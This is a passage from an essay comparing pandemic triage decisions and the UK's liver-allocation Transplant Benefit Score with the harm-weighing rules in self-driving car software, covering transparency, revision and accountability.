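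Governments couldn't avoid the problem by deciding to save as many lives as possible. No country puts saving lives above everything else. Canca points out that a country that did would outlaw driving, make exercise compulsory and keep the elderly in lockdown every flu season.

In *To Kill or Let Die*, the anthropologist Webb Keane (2021) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency valued a "statistical life" at about $9.6 million in 2020, whatever the person's age or income. At that price, 300,000 deaths amount to a loss of about $2.9 trillion. Keane cites an economic analysis which concluded that carrying on as normal during the pandemic would avert a severe recession but cause hundreds of thousands more deaths, whose cost would exceed the economic benefit.

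*Law, Ethics and Lockdowns* reaches the opposite conclusion. It reviews the costs and benefits of Britain's lockdowns and finds that they appeared to breach widely accepted criteria for coercive health measures. Both analyses weigh the harms of closing against the harms of staying open.

### Who gets the ventilator

Ventilator guidelines are closer to software because they rank individual patients by stated criteria, as the formulas for allocating donated organs do. Keane cites a review of sixty medical centres' policies that found a consensus that patients most likely to survive should come first. He also cites a report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that gave the highest priority to saving the most years of life.

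A model policy that the University of Pittsburgh published in the spring of 2020 combined these aims. Each patient received one to four points for how badly her organs were failing. She received two more if she had another illness likely to shorten her life, or four if it would probably kill her within a year. Patients with the lowest totals came first for a ventilator, and younger patients won ties. A patient with one point for organ failure and two for heart disease would therefore rank behind a patient with two points for organ failure and no other illness, even though the first patient's organs were in better condition.

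The two aims can conflict sharply. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it.

| Patient | Gain in chance of survival | Years left if she survives | Expected life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 0.3 | 50 | 15 |

Counting lives favours A, while counting expected life-years favours B. Over 1,000 such pairs, a hospital that always chose A would save 500 people, who would gain 5,000 years of life in total. If it always chose B, it would save only 300 people, but they would gain 15,000 years.

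A hospital could count both lives and years by giving one point for each life and *w* points for each year. Patient A then scores 0.5 + 5*w* and patient B scores 0.3 + 15*w*, so B gets the ventilator whenever *w* is above 0.02. A committee that counted each year as a thirtieth of a life might think it had made years a minor consideration, but a thirtieth is above 0.02, so the years would still decide this case in B's favor.

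The argument for B is that she stands to lose much more. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist who helped write guidelines of this kind, said that "how many years of life you save is a relevant ethical concern". The sociologist Gil Eyal (2020), in *Beware the Trolley Zealots*, quotes this remark and rejects it. Eyal thinks hospitals should consider only whom the ventilator is more likely to save, so he would choose A. Age may affect that estimate, but he denies that an older person's remaining years are worth less.

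There is another reason to favour the young. According to Eyal, Frances Kamm argues that a child should come before an elderly person because the child has lived fewer years, not because she has more left. The two reasons usually favour the same person, but they can conflict. If a 30-year-old has an illness that will kill her in five years and a healthy 60-year-old can expect 25 more, counting future years favours the older patient, while Kamm's reason favours the younger one.

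Even Eyal's single criterion, a patient's chance of survival, disadvantages poor people and minorities. He warns that the illnesses that lower this chance are more common among them. A policy that also counted life-years could penalise them again for some of the same illnesses.

An engineer looking for a precedent will therefore find several that conflict. The Environmental Protection Agency ignored age, the report in the *New England Journal* counted years of life, and the Pittsburgh policy used age to break ties. Pandemic policy shows that institutions make such choices, but it can't show which one a self-driving car should follow.

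### Canca's exchange with Eyal

Eyal wrote his essay in the first months of the pandemic to criticize the habit of treating reopening as a trolley problem. The comparison suggests that there are only two options and that somebody knows the odds of each. Eyal uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. He thought the pandemic was a case of uncertainty, and that calculations of the lives lost under each option hid this.

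He also objected to how trolley cases treat time. Supporters of reopening warned that unemployment would cause "deaths of despair" from suicide, alcohol and drugs. Those deaths would come years later, if at all, and a government could do a lot in the meantime to prevent them. Comparing them directly with this month's Covid deaths made them seem just as inevitable.

Eyal wrote that once a decision is reduced to arithmetic, "a machine placed at the switch would do the best job", and he noted that self-driving car enthusiasts had eagerly taken up the trolley problem. He did not want to live under a government that could calculate which lives were expendable, or let an algorithm do it. He contrasted this with a rabbinical story in which Moses leaves his flock in the desert to rescue one lost lamb. A society that thought about the epidemic in those terms, he argued, would mobilise to protect its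 weakest members, even if that required sacrifices.

Canca, a philosopher who founded the AI Ethics Lab in Boston, agrees that the pandemic doesn't fit the trolley problem, because the serious proposals were for a gradual exit from lockdown. A country would first lock down, then build up testing and tracing, let people at low risk return to work and school, and let the vulnerable follow once it could control new outbreaks quickly. In trolley terms, the driver can slow the trolley down, switch it back, and move people off the track. Some people are also on both tracks, since the old and ill suffer most from both an endless lockdown and a hasty exit.

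But she defends weighing harms, which Eyal attacks. She points out that Foot, Thomson and Kamm weren't utilitarians, and that they used trolley cases to find out what matters besides numbers. A person also doesn't have to be a utilitarian to estimate what a policy will do. She thinks a government that refuses to compare likely harms because they are uncertain has given up on moral reasoning.

Canca also argues that Eyal is inconsistent, because choosing the patient who is more likely to be saved is a way of weighing consequences. If dignity and an equal right to care were all that mattered, she says, a lottery or first come, first served would be easier to justify. She adds that if nobody can estimate risks in a pandemic, Eyal has no basis for saying that nurses and shop workers face greater risks and deserve extra pay for them.

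In a September reply, *Moral Philosophy or The Sociology of Morals?*, Eyal (2020) concedes that trolley cases can support non-utilitarian conclusions and agrees that a gradual exit doesn't fit their structure. He says he never meant that a society should save every life at any cost, and he doesn't reject all risk assessment. He asks who assigns the weights, and how the people being weighed will react when they find out. American students who heard they were at low risk went to parties and spread the virus, so the estimates no longer held.

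Canca's argument about weighing harms is stronger than Eyal's. Her point about ventilators seems right, and his reply doesn't answer it. But he asks a good question about who assigns the weights, and it applies to a carmaker at least as much as to a health ministry.

Eyal's objection to calculation applies less to cars. He accepts risk assessment where everyone involved shares its assumptions and regulators can keep people's behaviour close to them, as in insurance. Road traffic is much more like insurance than a new virus. Most drivers keep to their lanes and stop at red lights, and insurers have decades of crash records, with good figures lacking only for dilemma situations.

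### Grandfather or the economy

Keane describes how the argument went in public. In March 2020 Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, who was about to turn seventy, said on Fox News that he would risk his own survival to preserve the country for his grandchildren. Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, answered on Twitter that "my mother is not expendable". Keane observes that both men thought the country had to sacrifice either its grandparents or its economy, and that they disagreed only about which to sacrifice.

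Keane then shows that either side could use the doctrine of double effect. Patrick and Cuomo could each describe his own policy as letting a harm happen and the other's as killing. In Patrick's version, a lockdown pushes the economy in front of the trolley to save the grandparents further down the track, while in Cuomo's, reopening pushes the grandparents in front of it to save the economy.

Framing the choice as lives or the economy made it easy to overlook people who stood to lose either way, though some on the left worried about what lockdowns would do to them. Only about a quarter of American workers could do their jobs from home. The rest, including most service workers, faced unemployment if businesses closed and infection if they stayed open. Keane says that even wearing a mask eventually became an either/or political statement.

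Keane claims only that the political debate resembled trolley cases, and the resemblance doesn't show that trolley cases caused the debate to harden. Patrick and Cuomo weren't discussing philosophy, and American politics was bitterly divided before the virus arrived. But the headlines about Mercedes reduced self-driving cars to a similar choice, between the passenger and the child, and a reader faced with that choice is unlikely to ask why the car was going so fast.

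### Who answers for the rule

A minister who imposes a lockdown must defend it in parliament and at the next election. A carmaker answers to customers, regulators and courts, but perhaps none of them has seen the weights its planning software gives to different harms. A government could remove much of this difference by making companies publish the weights, or by setting them itself.

Publishing a rule helps only if people can tell how it affects them. Staff at Stanford's medical centre protested in December 2020 after an algorithm gave people working from home priority for vaccination over those on the Covid wards, according to the University of Cambridge. Stanford apologised and promised to revise the plan. The staff on the wards could compare their places in the queue with other people's and complain while there was still time to change it. A cyclist has no similar way to compare the room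 a self-driving car gives her with the room it gives a truck.

A rule can also escape scrutiny because nobody seems to have made it. Many Americans fear "death panels", small groups of officials who would decide which patients to treat. But Keane argues that the same people accept a health system that rations care by what patients and their insurers will pay, because no one appears to be choosing. The fourth step of the comparison with AI implies that this default is also a choice, as is the room a car happens to leave for cyclists.

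### Time to change the rule

Governments could tighten or relax restrictions as infections rose and fell, and hospitals could revise their criteria. In March 2020 NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, told doctors to use a frailty scale when considering patients for intensive care. Disability groups objected that people with stable, lifelong conditions would wrongly score as frail, and NICE changed the guideline within a week.

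The fair comparison is between a triage guideline and a car's software, since people can revise both. But a doctor at the bedside can notice that the guideline doesn't fit a patient, while a car can't reconsider its rule in the middle of a skid. The manufacturer can correct the rule only after somebody has studied the crash, and by then the same rule may have determined the outcome of other crashes.

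Eyal warns that when officials keep changing the numerical targets that decide who gets what, the public soon stops trusting them. People also adapt to a rule once they know it, as the students did and as pedestrians may do around self-driving cars. A carmaker therefore has reason to test its weights thoroughly before release instead of relying on updates.

### Named victims and statistical ones

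When a government ended a lockdown, nobody could say which people would die as a result, whereas a doctor who had one ventilator for two patients could see them both. Keane argues that Americans respond much more readily to individuals in danger than to statistics. Nobody seemed to need to calculate the expense of rescuing the boys trapped in a cave in Thailand in 2018, but deaths from diabetes or car crashes do not prompt a similar effort. He quotes a medical ethicist who said that doctors compete for ventilators because "each doctor's patient is more important than the other guy's patient".

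This is a reason to write the rule before anyone knows the patients' names. Engineers are already in that position because they write their rules before any crash happens. Distance makes it easier to be impartial, but it also makes deaths easier to accept. In March 2020, Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin reassured the public that the virus was a death sentence for "no more than 3.4 percent of our population", which is about 11 million Americans. An engineer reading a table of risks per million overtakes could also accept deaths too easily.

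The comparison is weakest where it treats killing people like failing to save them. If a hospital gives the ventilator to B, A dies of her disease, whereas a car that hits a cyclist kills him. In Foot's terms, the hospital is dividing its help, while hitting the cyclist breaks a duty not to injure. So a ventilator guideline is no precedent for swerving into someone on the pavement to spare people in the road. It is a better precedent when everyone at risk is already in the car's path, because the car will then injure somebody whatever it does.

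Lockdowns fall somewhere in between. A state that reopens lets people infect one another, while closing shops directly takes away their owners' income. Governments do both to people who are not otherwise in danger, so these decisions are closer to a self-driving car's choices than allocating ventilators is.

### Who agreed to the risk

Canca's sharpest criticism of Moses is that he put the whole flock at risk without asking them, while taking much less risk himself, if any. Patrick at least offered his own life, but reopening would also have exposed people who had made no such offer, and he didn't mention that he could infect them if he caught the virus. Keane points out that nobody asks the victims of an economic crisis which way the trolley should go either.

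Governments routinely impose risks without individual consent, and they justify this by elections and by laws that bind everyone, neither of which a car company can appeal to. If pandemic policy is a precedent for crash rules, it supports having them written by a legislature, or by a regulator acting under its authority, but not by a manufacturer deciding privately with its engineers.

Pandemic policy also suggests how to treat people who bear more than their share of the danger. Eyal wanted frontline workers to receive extra pay, job security and priority for protective equipment. Canca objected that paying people who have no real choice takes their desperation for granted, and asked what justified exposing them at all. Money is even less adequate for cyclists, since a payment after a crash can't help one who has been killed. Priority for protection would be better. When vaccines arrived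 in December 2020, one argument for vaccinating frontline workers early was that their jobs exposed them most to other people. By the same reasoning, a car could leave cyclists and pedestrians more room than minimizing total harm would require.

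## What organ-allocation formulas show about delegated choices

Hospitals wrote ventilator guidelines for an emergency, but Britain routinely uses a formula to rank patients for scarce livers. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has used the Transplant Benefit Score to decide, for many donated livers, which adult should get the first offer. It reported 781 patients on the UK liver transplant list at the end of March 2025.

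The score is a formula that statisticians fitted to the records of past patients, and it stays the same until they change it. This makes it simpler than the software in a self-driving car, but it has been used for years to make real choices between people, and outsiders have checked the results.

### How the score ranks patients

Before 2018 the local transplant centre got the first offer of a liver and usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient. Planners considered three aims for a national scheme, which the charity British Liver Trust describes as follows:

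- **Need** puts the sickest patients first, because they are the most likely to die waiting.
- **Utility** puts first the patients who will live longest after a transplant.
- **Benefit** puts first the patients who will gain the most extra life from a transplant, compared with not having one.

The planners chose benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that they had used a simulation to compare all three aims with the old system, and that benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. The planners could use these results to choose an aim only because officials had already decided to judge the scheme by how long people survive after joining the list.

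NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient that go into the score, including age, type of disease, kidney function, several blood tests and, for patients with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. The score also uses six facts about the donor, such as age, cause of death and diabetes, so the same patient gets a different score for each liver.

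Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind the score, which they built from the national transplant registry. One predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list, and the other how long she will survive after a transplant. Each model produces a curve showing the probability that she is still alive on each future day. The area under a curve is the number of days she can expect to live in the period it covers. The score is the difference between the two areas,

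score = ∫₀ᵀ [S₁(*t*) − S₀(*t*)] d*t*,

where S₁(*t*) is the probability that she is alive *t* days after receiving this liver, S₀(*t*) is the probability that she is alive after *t* days without a transplant, and *T* is five years, or about 1,826 days. If she can expect to live 1,600 of those days with the liver and 400 without it, her score is 1,200.

When a liver becomes available, a computer first picks one of two lists at random. Nine times in ten it picks the list of patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and ranks them by score. One time in ten it picks the list of patients with other conditions (variant syndromes), and ranks them by waiting time. That one-in-ten chance reflects the second group's share of new patients, so this is a weighted lottery of the kind some philosophers proposed for Taurek's rescue cases, except that it is held between groups.

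The computer calculates scores to five decimal places and breaks any remaining tie by registration number. The fifth decimal place represents less than a second of predicted life, and no doctor could predict survival that precisely.

### What doctors can refuse

Doctors decide who joins the waiting list, and some patients, such as those whose livers have suddenly failed, get offers before the score is used. When the computer selects a patient, the patient's transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond. The surgeon can refuse the liver but can't give it to someone else on the centre's list. If centres decline a liver for seven selected patients because of a problem with the donor or the organ, any centre can try to claim it for a patient it chooses.

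The scheme is also limited to livers from donors who died after a brain injury. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre, where doctors choose who gets it.

Surgeons use their right to refuse. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers the period up to September 2025. Outside the first wave of Covid, 4,419 livers went to the list of patients with chronic disease or cancer, and surgeons transplanted just over half of them (2,389) into a patient the computer had named. One patient received 34 offers.

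These surgeons are clearly using their own judgment, unlike people with automation bias, who approve whatever the computer suggests. But they are judging whether a particular liver suits a particular patient, not whether somebody else should have come first. A surgeon in Leeds can't compare her patient with hundreds of others across the country in 45 minutes, so her review leaves the ranking itself unchecked. A regulator who tested a self-driving car's brakes and sensors but never examined its cost function would leave a similar gap.

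### How a five-year limit changes the order

Suppose two patients would both die almost immediately without a transplant. With one, the first would live for 40 years and the second for five. Both get the same score because the formula counts only the first five years, which leaves out the first patient's other 35.

The limit can also reverse the order. In the next invented example, the younger patient can survive longer without a transplant, and all the predictions are exactly right.

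| Patient | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Full gain | Gain within 5 years | Gain within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 | 2 | 40 | 38 | 3 | 8 |
| Aged 65 | 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The older patient comes first under a five-year limit, but the order reverses at nine and a half years, so a ten-year limit puts the younger patient first. The order can change in this way without anyone holding a view about the value of young and old lives. According to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, the designers used five years because they lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme.

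A committee might still have put the older patient first if it had discussed the case openly. Without a transplant she will die within six months, while the younger patient can wait for another liver, so giving her this one may save both. But that depends on how many livers become available in the next two years and whether he ever reaches the top of the list. The limit put her first without anyone considering either question.

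Planning software for cars contains similar settings. If a planner scores each path over the next three seconds, it ignores any danger to a cyclist that begins in the fourth. The Munich planner's harm scale doesn't distinguish death from serious injury. Engineers may choose such settings because data or computing power is limited, but the settings still affect who bears the risk.

### What the critics found

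The patient organisations quote a 2024 study by Attia and colleagues, who calculated scores for patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. They measured disease severity with UKELD, a British scale based on blood tests.

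| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by this measure, but the older patients' median score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could score highly enough to expect an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The researchers found that the American and Eurotransplant systems did not favour either age group.

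Both figures for survival with a transplant are close to the 1,826-day limit, so the formula gives a transplant about the same value for a 30-year-old as for a 65-year-old. Their scores differ almost entirely because of predicted survival without a transplant. Between these age groups, the formula therefore measures little except need, although the planners wanted it to combine need with utility.

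If older patients do die that much sooner without a transplant, they have a strong claim to go first. Attia and colleagues doubt that the predictions are accurate, partly because of biases in the waiting-list data. For example, the sickest patients often get a transplant, so the records contain little evidence of how long they would have lived without one. Their own study is also limited, because it used patients from one unit, supplemented with synthetic data, and compared scores rather than the number of deaths in each group.

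The pattern appeared only when researchers compared whole groups and checked that the groups were equally ill. Nobody could have found it by looking at one offer, because each time a liver went to a 65-year-old, her doctors could point to a high score and a serious illness. People who investigate self-driving cars will need to make the same kind of comparison. To find out whether the software treats cyclists unfairly, they would have to compare many thousands of overtakes and allow for speed, road width and traffic, as Attia and colleagues allowed for disease.

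The scheme also had problems with liver cancer. In March 2023 Attia and other doctors wrote to the *Lancet* about what they called "implausible algorithm output". The patient organisations say that monitoring led to an adjustment meant to correct an unintended consequence for cancer patients on the list. In April 2025 they were still asking whether it had worked. Real errors are harder to notice because a low score for a cancer patient isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone whose liver still works fairly well may gain less from a transplant over five years than someone whose liver is failing.

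### Whether fewer people died waiting

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and that patients lived longer after joining the list. Survival after a transplant didn't get worse, although surgeons might have feared it would if livers went to sicker people.

The longer record is less impressive, because the scheme's worst years were about the same as the years before it, although its best were clearly better. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent under the scheme. The share within two years of joining was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme and has been 9 to 14 per cent since.

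It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from the formula, because comparing the years before and after can't separate its effect from those of other changes. Britain started sharing these livers nationally at the same time, which might have saved lives under any ranking, and then Covid disrupted the whole service.

Even a real fall in deaths wouldn't answer the complaint about age, because total deaths can fall while one group does worse. Attia and colleagues accept that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell, and add that death rates became equal across age groups as livers moved from younger to older patients. A defender could call that fair. The critics could answer that equal death rates still leave younger patients losing more, because someone who dies at 30 loses far more than someone who dies at 70. Safety figures for self-driving cars have the same problem if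 they give only total deaths.

### How slowly the formula changed

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer. The policy in force from October 2025 still lists inpatient status among the score's inputs, so a patient who reads the list can't tell that it may no longer affect their score.

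A formal review of the scheme followed in 2025. *NLOS*, PSC Support's response to the review committee's draft report, describes several of the recommendations. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people in their thirties or younger. In the draft, the committee recommended that a revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a need-based score that would account for quality of life, a tool for calculating scores, and a way to appeal a patient's priority.

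By the end of 2025 the committee had finished its work, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* named Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead the changes. Rowe had co-written the critical studies, and Mumford is the organisation's head of transplant statistics. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025), statisticians were still examining in November what effect the recommendations would have. PSC Support complains that some earlier adjustments had not been made more than five years after doctors agreed on them.

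A carmaker can send new software to its whole fleet much faster than that, but this can also spread mistakes quickly. In September 2019, when NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change affected the number of patients on the list of named offers, and staff removed it after eight days. A similar accident in a car's planner could affect millions of journeys in that time.

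### Whether better predictions would help

Machine learning might predict survival more accurately than the current formula. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* argues that more sophisticated algorithms could make it more practical to allocate organs by expected outcome, which has been difficult because doctors can't predict survival with much confidence.

Better predictions would correct some errors, such as a wrong estimate of how long older patients live without a transplant, but they wouldn't correct the five-year limit. In the example of the patients aged 25 and 65, the limit decided who came first even though every prediction was perfect.

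Cave and colleagues explain in *Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19* (*BMJ*, 2021) that an AI system doesn't account for any harm left out of its objective function, the equivalent of a car's cost function. Their example is software that predicts deaths from Covid to help hospitals set priorities. If the people at risk of long Covid aren't the same people who are likely to die, a hospital that relies on the software could increase the total harm.

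The liver score leaves out suffering. One patient told the charities that she itched so constantly that she could hardly sleep and feared being sectioned. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had planned to end their own life if things got worse. Neither fact would have raised their scores. Similarly, a car's planner that counts only collisions would give no weight to frightening a cyclist so badly that she stops cycling.

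Cave and colleagues also cite a review of 145 models for diagnosing Covid, 57 of which used AI to analyse images. The reviewers judged every one to be at high risk of bias. The models date from early in the pandemic, and the rating concerns how researchers built and tested them, so it doesn't prove that each gave wrong answers. But the review shows what can happen when many teams build medical software quickly from poor data.

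Cave and colleagues say officials should have ethical checks "accelerated, but not abandoned" during a crisis, which is possible only if somebody has decided beforehand whom to consult and how. Carmakers could follow this advice after a fatal crash, when they will be under pressure to change the software within days. If they had already agreed to consult cyclists' groups and disability organisations about any change to the planner's weights, they could do so in that time, but otherwise they will probably consult nobody.

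### Publishing the rule and appealing against it

Critics knew enough about the liver formula to test it by recalculating the scores, which patients are less able to do. The charities say that the weight given to each input is unclear. They want independent experts to review the calculation, and they want it explained publicly. PSC Support thinks an appeal could work only if patients can see and understand their scores.

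Patients also need a way to appeal. Doctors can ask a national panel to admit an unusual patient to the waiting list, but PSC Support's call for an appeals process "for prioritisation" implies that patients had no established way to challenge their ranking. Some get help informally. PSC Support says that when centres themselves choose who receives a liver, doctors can give one to a patient whose score has left them waiting too long, and it wants to keep this arrangement until a new scheme proves fair. But a patient's chances then depend partly on which centre treats them.

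A patient on the waiting list has time to ask why others keep coming first, but a cyclist in a crash doesn't, so people who can speak for cyclists have to challenge the rule in advance. The liver charities challenged the allocation formula for their patients by collecting 103 signatures in a week and asking for a review of how it used age. Within months, the committee's draft recommended changing it. Cyclists' groups could do the same only if they knew how the car's planner weighed risks to cyclists and if a public body had a duty to answer them.
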